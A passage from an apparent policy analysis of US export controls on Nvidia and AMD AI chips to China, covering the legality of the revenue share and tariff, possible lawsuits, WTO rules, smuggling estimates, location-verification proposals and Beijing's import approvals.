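| 25 percent tariff | $20,000 | $5,000 | $250 million |

In the last case, the government receives only 18.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the order. If the tariff were charged on the full sale price, it would come to about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026.

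The two payments are also due at different times. Under a revenue share, Nvidia pays only after a sale. The importer owes the tariff when the chips enter the United States, before anyone knows whether Beijing will admit them. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but Trump's proclamation rules out such refunds for these chips.

Pillsbury suggests a possible way around the tariff. US customs law lets companies import goods for testing without paying duty if they post a bond and export the goods within a set time, and H200s enter the US for testing. But customs officials would have a strong reason to refuse the bond, because accepting it would leave the government with nothing from the China sales.

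### The ban on licence fees

Section 4815(c) of ECRA provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. BIS cannot charge such a fee under its catch-all power to take other necessary action, because that power excludes anything the law prohibits.

The 15 percent share appears to break this ban. Trump said that if he allowed the sales, he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something". Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that ECRA gives the government no basis for demanding the money.

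The government's best reply is that Congress banned charges for handling an application, and Nvidia would owe the 15 percent only on later sales. Critics sometimes describe the ban too broadly. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) says it covers fees for "issuing export licenses", but the wording Congress passed does not mention issuing.

The ban probably still covers the 15 percent share. Officials must consider an application before they approve it, and a promise of payment that persuades them to approve it is connected with that consideration. Otherwise, BIS could not charge $50 to open an application but could demand $1 billion to approve it, which would be odd.

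### Taxes on exports

The payments also raise two constitutional problems. The first is that only Congress can levy taxes. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished a fee for a particular service from a charge that raises general revenue, and read a law on agency fees as allowing only fees for services. A payment of $202.5 million on an order for 50,000 chips is more than BIS spends reviewing the order. The executive branch cannot collect that much for the Treasury without clear permission from Congress.

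The other problem is the Constitution's Export Clause, which reads "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Even Congress cannot authorise an export tax, so a new law would not fix this problem.

Courts have applied the clause to charges that the government did not call export taxes. In *Thames & Mersey* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on marine insurance for exported goods, because exporters could hardly ship without insurance. In 1998 it considered a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value. The government called the charge a user fee, but the Court found that it "bears the indicia of a tax", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* A ship's use of a harbour depends on its size and the length of its stay, not on the value of its cargo.

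A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Trafigura v. United States* (2022), a case about a charge on exported crude oil. It asked whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it matched a government service. Both chip payments depend on value and neither pays for a service. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that the 15 percent share was clearly not a user fee and that he could only characterise it as a tax.

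But the Export Clause protects only goods "exported from any State". TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and an H20 shipped directly from there to China never left an American state. Cato considers the constitutional claim weaker for that reason. Dong notes that the Supreme Court has not directly decided the question. An opponent of the 15 percent share would therefore do better to rely on ECRA's fee ban, which applies wherever the chips are shipped from.

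BIS requires H200 chips bound for China to pass through the United States, which lets the government tax them as imports. But because the chips are then exported from the United States, the Export Clause also applies.

### Whether the tariff avoids the objections

Formally, the tariff avoids each objection. Customs officers collect the money, so BIS charges no licence fee. The importer owes it on entry, so it is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Congress passed Section 232, so the president can claim congressional authorisation. Loveless, a lawyer, reports in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (2026) that supporters defend the charge as a lawful national security tariff.

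Dong argues that only the form of the payment has changed. The government now collects it at customs instead of through the licensing office, but Nvidia still pays for access to the Chinese market. She also points out that the tariff does not fit its stated reason. Trump justified it by American dependence on foreign chips, then exempted almost every chip that Americans would use.

The tariff is easiest to defend against a claim that it violates the fee ban. An importer owes the duty whether or not BIS grants a licence, and even if nobody has applied for one. To find a violation, a court would have to treat two legal acts under different statutes as a single scheme. Trump's statements support that view, but judges are often reluctant to look beyond the text of a national security proclamation.

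The Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976) helps the government on Section 232, because it let President Ford use the section to charge fees on imported oil. But those fees were meant to reduce oil imports. The H200 tariff taxes imports that the government requires and exempts those that create the dependence it objects to. A court could uphold charges under Section 232 in general and still find that this one does not "adjust" imports for a security purpose.

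The Export Clause is the most serious threat to the tariff. Exporters can't escape a general tax just because they later send the goods abroad. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court allowed a tax on cheese made for export because the same tax applied to cheese made for Americans. The H200 tariff would be easier to defend if it applied to every H200 entering the country. Because of the exemptions, a cloud company in Virginia pays nothing, while an exporter to Shanghai pays 25 percent on an identical chip. A court that looked at who actually pays would have good reason to call this an export tax.

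The government could fix that by taxing chips for American data centres as well, but this would raise costs for the AI industry it wants to support. It could also drop the charge and keep the quantity limits, which do not depend on it.

### Who could sue

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people can usually ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from those provisions (section 4821 of the U.S. Code). The 1979 Act had a similar exemption, which a National Academies study criticised for leaving exporters without review of adverse decisions.

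AMD therefore can't ask a judge to decide that the US-sales cap should be 60 percent instead of 50, or that Tencent received too many chips. Congress wrote in ECRA that the export control system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and the unpublished buyer allowances don't fit that description well. But such a general aim is unlikely to give an exporter a right to sue.

Courts can still stop an agency that plainly exceeds its powers and acts "contrary to a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory", in the wording Dong quotes. The fee ban is a prohibition of this kind, but ECRA has no similar ban on quantity conditions. Dong notes that two earlier challenges to BIS's authority failed to identify a specific command that the bureau had broken. Courts can also hear constitutional claims. The exemption does not cover the tariff, because Trump imposed it under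 a different law, and an importer could challenge it in the Court of International Trade.

A plaintiff must also have standing, meaning an injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest standing because they would make the payments. But they have little reason to sue, because they earn far more from the sales than they lose in payments and the government decides their next license applications.

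Dong, who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, wants someone to sue and lists many other possible plaintiffs. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei face new competition from the licensed chips. American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who no longer need to rent computing power. AI developers such as OpenAI compete with the Chinese companies that receive the chips, and other TSMC customers may have to wait longer for production. Dong argues that the licences caused all these injuries and that the government would not have granted the licences without the payments.

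That last step is the weak point, because BIS could go on licensing H200s for free if a court struck down the tariff. Huawei would then face the same competition as before, so winning the case would not remedy its injury. Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without payment, but the January rule gives other reasons for allowing them and does not mention the payment.

Chinese buyers could avoid this difficulty by arguing that the charge raises the prices they pay, though Dong thinks they would rather pay than sue. States could argue that the payments reduce the profits they tax. California taxes corporate profits at 8.84 percent, so it would lose about $3 million if Nvidia absorbed the whole $337.5 million tariff in the example and the state could tax 10 percent of Nvidia's profits. The government could reply that California still gains, because without the licence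 Nvidia would have no profit on the order to tax.

Nobody appears to have sued over either payment as of early December 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2025 that it was unclear where a challenge might come from, and Dong was still calling for a plaintiff in January 2026.

### World trade rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally allow taxes on exports and forbid quotas, which is almost the reverse of the US Constitution. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade bars members from limiting exports through quotas or licences, but does not cover duties or taxes. The US-sales cap would normally break this rule, and it also treats China differently from other members, which the agreement generally forbids. The 25 percent tariff has a separate problem, because the United States has promised WTO members duty-free entry for semiconductors and computers.

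The United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military and an emergency in international relations. Washington holds that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed since 2019, and in 2022 they rejected that defence of the American steel and aluminium tariffs imposed under Section 232.

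China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022 and could challenge the newer limits too. A victory would have little practical effect, because the United States could appeal and a ruling under appeal is not binding. The appeal would go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members.

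## Whether the limits can be checked

Even a lawful limit depends on accurate counting, which BIS does not do itself. The seller knows how many chips it has shipped to American customers, the Chinese buyer knows how many it still has, and the data centre's operator knows how much computing it rents out.

| Limit | What must be measured | Who holds the figure | Who can check it | What a check can miss |
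|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-sales cap | Chips shipped for use in the United States, and chips exported to China | The seller, and partly customs | BIS, from sales and customs records | Chips that leave the country after an American sale |
| Buyer allowance | Chips that a Chinese company has received and still holds | Exporters for deliveries, the buyer for the rest | BIS, but inside China only with Beijing's cooperation | Resale after delivery |
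| Remote-compute threshold | TPP rented to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent | The data centre's operator | The exporter, by asking, and BIS, by requesting records or visiting | Hidden owners, resellers and new customers |

### Shipments to American customers

Exporters report their own US sales totals when they apply. The independent laboratory tests how powerful the chips are, but no outsider has to confirm how many the exporter has sold. In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it did not commit to an audit or a timetable.

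BIS can get sales records on request. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

Such records are better evidence of what Nvidia shipped than of where the chips are now. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Nvidia may not know whether the last buyer kept the chip in the United States.

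Smuggling can therefore raise the cap. Suppose a reseller in Texas buys 1,000 H200s, declares them for American use and secretly ships them to China. Nvidia would count them in good faith as American sales, and its cap on licensed exports would rise by 500. China could end up with 1,500 more H200s, while the official figures would still show exports at half of American sales.

The export side of the calculation is easier to check because exporters file electronic declarations. Customs should also have some evidence of American use, since importers must claim an exemption to avoid the 25 percent tariff on H200s. But the tariff took effect only in January 2026, and most of the H200s that count towards the cap were probably sold earlier.

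### Chips held by a Chinese buyer

BIS can work out how many chips a Chinese company has received by adding up deliveries from every exporter, but finding out what happens to the chips after delivery is much harder. The January rule requires a description of the buyer's security arrangements before the sale, but does not require anyone to report later where the chips are. Officials could add that requirement to an individual licence.

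The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the effect of the H200 conditions will depend less on their wording than on how credibly officials can audit them in China, where American leverage is "inherently limited". Selling export-controlled chips is also legal within China, as Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026), so a company that resells its H200s there breaks only American rules.

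Suppose the Shanghai cloud company receives 50,000 H200s and sells 5,000 of them. An inspector who visits one of its data centres and finds 20,000 chips running has no reason for suspicion. To discover that 5,000 were missing, inspectors would have to count the chips at every site at about the same time and compare their serial numbers with the exporters' records.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that the three diverted servers to China with false documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

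Small purchases are even harder for an auditor to notice. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to trace at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and were bought through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts.

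### Computing sold to Chinese-owned customers

A data centre's operator knows which company signed the contract and how many chips it has reserved, but may not know who owns that company. If a Chinese group rents through a Singaporean subsidiary of a holding company elsewhere, the operator sees a customer in Singapore. If the customer is a reseller, the operator may not know who its users are.

The exporter knows even less, and its checks before a sale can't reveal customers the operator takes on later. If those customers push the operator over the threshold, BIS will find out only if the operator or someone else reports it, or if investigators obtain the operator's records.

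Those records have gaps too. An operator might rent 700 H200s to Chinese companies for most of a month and 900 for three days. The monthly average would be about 720, under the 757 that the threshold allows, even though the operator exceeded the threshold on those three days. An auditor would need a log of which customer had which chips at each moment, and usually only the operator has one.

### Estimates of smuggling

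How much these gaps matter depends partly on how many chips already reach China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diversion, an assumption influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000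 H100-equivalents.

The other calculation uses reports about the grey market inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the total because some buyers arrange smuggling themselves, and arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents across the two years. It then combined the two results, giving more weight to the first.

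CNAS (2025) had already estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that model to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results:

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median | Chips, 90% range | H100-equivalents, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 | 452,000 |
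| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Courts have not established either amount. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty with a range that includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

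Still, even the bottom of the range is large. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the median is more than the 450,000 to 540,000 H200s that Nvidia could export under the lower estimate of the US-sales cap.

### Criminal cases

In December 2025 US prosecutors unsealed a case against Hao Global, a Texas company, over the export and attempted export of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Epoch AI puts deliveries at 1,776 H100s, based on the plea deal. Those would be worth about $44 million at roughly $25,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for similar cases.

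The Super Micro case shows a similar gap. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment traces only $510 million of them to China, in April and May 2025, although it says that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. BISI describes another case from March 2026, in which three people allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and signed false statements that the equipment was not going to China. Many of the volume limits also rely on signed statements of this kind.

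In July 2026, Singapore's police charged four companies with fraud, three of them from a group called Aperia, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges and Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Epoch AI's list attributes about 10,000 chips to Aperia. When the first charges came in February 2025, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers had gone to Malaysia and that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. He had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

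Nvidia has changed its public position on whether its chips are being smuggled. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, and he blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

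### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is under suspicion because its reported imports exceed the number of processors Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 processors, or 37 percent, unaccounted for.

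A gap of that size needs explaining, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because some of the processors could have been in storage, in transit, at a site nobody counted or with a lawful buyer.

US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025 and interviewed its then chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. BIS had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, which it confirmed with Commerce on November 16, 2026.

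A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS needs less evidence to list a company than prosecutors need to convict it, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion had happened.

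Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company also says it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors. In February 2026, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company. The census could settle the matter if the law firm matches serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and shares the result with BIS.

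### Location verification

Several researchers and members of Congress want exported chips to confirm where they are. The leading method uses signal delay. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres, *d*, has an upper bound:

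d ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2

Suppose a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, replies to a trusted server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away (300 × 4 ÷ 2). A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

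If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Shanghai. It might have been smuggled into China, or it might be in Johor on a slow network. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to investigate further, although a fast one can rule out smuggling into China. A missing reply is also inconclusive, since the chip could be switched off or deliberately disconnected from the internet.

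*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that estimating a chip's location from its response time is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Johor, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to respond from Johor.

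The method could help most with the US-sales cap, by showing that chips Nvidia counted as American sales are still in the United States. It is much weaker for checking buyer allowances. A trusted server in Seoul, about 870 kilometres from Shanghai, could at best show that a chip in Shanghai was within that distance, an area that contains many possible owners. For rented computing, the method shows where the chip is but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

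The technology is fairly close to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on H100s and says that Nvidia is developing its own version, which manufacturers could install through a firmware update. CSET compared five kinds of check, from video inspections to satellite positioning, and found that only signal delay and physical inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. However, Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay has serious limitations and that inspections remain a useful supplement.

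### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. Lawmakers are considering adding it to the annual defence bill.

The committee's version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to reliably check whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Cotton's original bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

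Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including signal delay, facility inspections and company statements. The choice matters because a company's statement would add little to the certifications that BIS already collects. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An operator with a month's warning could borrow chips to fill its empty racks.

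Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's operation. That answers the objection about kill switches but doesn't fully answer the worry about security, because any new function that communicates with outside servers gives attackers another target.

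The industry also disputes whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. On November 30, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud providers must use its location software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

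### BIS's capacity to check

In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be.

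BIS has a small staff for this work. Bloomberg's figures on staff losses imply that about 430 people remained to write rules, review licences and enforce controls on every kind of product, though BIS says it hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. In fiscal year 2023, before those changes, it completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, and AI chips were only one of the goods it had to cover.

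A small team could count the licensed chips if it had access to them. The 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would fill about 110,000 servers with eight chips each. If one inspector could check 500 servers a day, ten could check them all in 22 working days. But American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China. If the government blocks a visit, BIS can restrict the company, but it still won't know where the chips are.

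Data centres in other countries are usually easier to visit, but there are far more of them. Just 95 servers with eight H200s each are enough to cross the remote-compute threshold, so BIS cannot check only the largest sites. It would also have to trace who owns each site's customers, and do so again whenever the customers change.

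## Beijing's approval of purchases

A US licence lets Nvidia export chips to a named Chinese company, but the company also needs Beijing's permission to import them. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, decides on each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing an August 2026 Financial Times report. Customs officers can also stop the chips at the border.

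Suppose BIS licenses 50,000 H200s for the Shanghai cloud company and the NDRC approves only 10,000. The company can install 10,000 chips in Shanghai, and the licence for the other 40,000 is of little use. Chinese officials have mostly instructed companies in private, so most accounts of Beijing's conditions rely on anonymous sources.

### From warnings to import permits

Beijing began discouraging purchases soon after the Trump administration reversed its halt on H20 sales in July 2025. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

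In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for work connected to the government or national security. The Financial Times reported that the internet regulator, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology were discouraging purchases. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under the licences Washington granted that month, less than 1 percent of what it had expected to sell in a single quarter before the US halt.

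China restricted purchases even of chips that did not need a US licence. In September 2025 the internet regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay below the US thresholds. In October customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports, the Financial Times reported.

In January 2026, the same week that BIS announced its new review policy, Chinese customs authorities also blocked the H200, telling customs agents that the chip was not permitted, according to Reuters. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, on conditions that the NDRC was still working out. But by May, none of the roughly ten Chinese buyers that the US had cleared had received any chips, AsiaOne reported. Jensen Huang told investors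 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

### The conditions on H200 purchases

In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials could approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, adds that this was less than half of what the companies had requested and that officials were still discussing the number.

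The companies had therefore asked Beijing to approve purchases of at least 400,000 chips, far fewer than the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that exporters had asked Washington to license. The companies may have asked only for what they thought they could get. The two figures may also cover different groups of buyers.

Beijing also wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This gives up much of the benefit of the H200's memory. It would also be hard to enforce, because a company could train a model on its H200s and then run it on the same chips.

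Officials have also considered a more direct link to domestic chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that one proposal would require companies to buy Chinese chips in a certain ratio to the H200s they order. Nobody has reported an agreed ratio, but if it were one Chinese chip for every two H200s, the Shanghai company would have to buy 25,000 Chinese chips to get 50,000 H200s. Its H200 purchases would then depend on how many chips Chinese factories could supply, while the US-sales cap would still tie Nvidia's exports to American purchases.

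### Why most of the chips are supposed to stay in Hong Kong

Beijing also wants each company to keep most of its US-licensed chips outside mainland China, and regulators have directed buyers towards Hong Kong. The Financial Times attributes this condition to Beijing, though it could be mistaken for a term of the US licence because James describes it as a limit on each company's "U.S.-licensed allowance". US officials would gain little from the condition, since American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

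The US rules help explain the choice of Hong Kong. BIS applies a presumption of denial to H200s that a Chinese company wants to install in other countries, so Hong Kong and Macau are the only places off the mainland where the chips satisfy both governments' policies.

Tom's Hardware concludes that Hong Kong can't power the chips. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10.2 kilowatts. The roughly 600,000 chips held in the city in November would fill 75,000 servers:

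75,000 × 10.2 kW = 765,000 kW, or 765 megawatts

Hong Kong uses roughly 45 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 5,100 megawatts. Running all the servers at full power would add about 15 percent to that, not counting cooling. A city could add that much over several years, but it would also need new data centres and grid connections. If the Shanghai company put 40,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would need about 51 megawatts, and the company couldn't use them until it found a site with that much spare power.

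The company might also have to go back to BIS. The exporter's application describes the physical security of the buyer's site, so a licence for chips in Shanghai may not cover a data centre in Hong Kong.

### Deliveries from July to November 2026

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the first official account of shipments on July 14. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler described "very few shipments" of H200s and equivalent chips to mainland China and Hong Kong under the licences. He gave no number in public.

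Larger deliveries began within weeks. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August 19, and a few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

| Date in 2026 | State of deliveries |
|---|---|
| May | No H200 deliveries to the approved Chinese companies |
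| July 14 | "Very few shipments" to the mainland and Hong Kong |
| August 19 | About 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| October 25 | $2.4 billion in licensed Nvidia sales over the previous three months |
| November 6 | About 10,000 chips each for several companies, and about 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| November 17 | Nvidia no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported that Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China despite the August deliveries. Nvidia had made the same assumption in February and May.

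Nvidia's August forecast was wrong about China. The company expected total revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter ending in October, according to Verdict, but reported $115.8 billion. The $2.4 billion from China accounted for nearly a third of the difference, though it was only about 2.2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's November forecast also leaves out China. Nvidia sold chips there in the previous quarter despite forecasting no sales, so Colette Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence of a halt than the forecast.

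AMD reported about $390 million in sales of its MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, more than six times what Nvidia earned from licensed H20s. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the orders dated from earlier in 2025 and had been waiting for a US licence (Sun, 2026), so the sales do not show that Chinese demand had recovered. AMD expected only about $100 million from China in the first quarter of 2026, and Su said it would not be prudent to forecast more.

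### The stock in Hong Kong

At $27,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter.

Most of those chips therefore probably did not appear in Nvidia's sales figures. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Both figures could be right if Nvidia moved many of these H200s to Hong Kong before completing the sales. The chips it moved would count toward the US-sales cap whether or not the buyers had paid.

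The stock is also close to the 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved by May. Nvidia may have stopped shipping because it had sent nearly all of those chips and had few licensed ones left. But this can't fully explain the halt, because BIS approved more buyers after May, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. A simpler explanation is that Nvidia already had three times as many chips in Hong Kong as Beijing was considering admitting, so it had little reason to send more. Kress did not confirm either explanation.

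### Which government's limit has been tighter

Since the summer of 2026, Beijing has been the tighter constraint on how many H200s Chinese companies can use on the mainland. The table compares the main limits with the chips companies have received or bought.

| Measure | H200s |
|---|---|
| US approvals by May 2026 | 579,868 |
| US-sales cap, lower estimate | 450,000–540,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
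| Licensed Nvidia sales, quarter to October 25, at $27,000 per chip | About 89,000 |
| Typical US allowance for a large buyer | 75,000–100,000 |
| Typical delivery to a large buyer | About 10,000 |

Beijing reportedly approved about a third as many H200s as the United States had, and less than half the lowest estimate of the US-sales cap.

The difference is larger for individual companies. Tencent and its subsidiaries had US approval for 150,000 chips, so a delivery of 10,000 would be less than 7 percent of their allowance if all the approvals were for H200s. The same delivery would be about 13 percent of the allowance for a company with approval for 75,000.

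High prices in mainland China also suggest that Beijing was limiting purchases. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person cited by AsiaOne. That is roughly $900,000, or more than $110,000 per chip including the rest of the server, compared with the $27,000 reported for a licensed H200. With mainland prices this high, weak demand cannot explain why hundreds of thousands of chips stayed in Hong Kong.

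Three people told Reuters that some buyers had got around the restrictions by bringing small quantities into the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. They did not give a number, but these shipments mean total deliveries may be somewhat higher than the amount officially permitted.

The US limits mattered more earlier in the year. In February, both governments were holding up sales, as Nvidia had a US licence for only small amounts of H200s and was still negotiating over the terms for ByteDance. The US limits could matter again if Beijing opened the market, because the chips in Hong Kong may already have taken Nvidia past the lower estimate of the US-sales cap.

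### Explanations for Beijing's restraint

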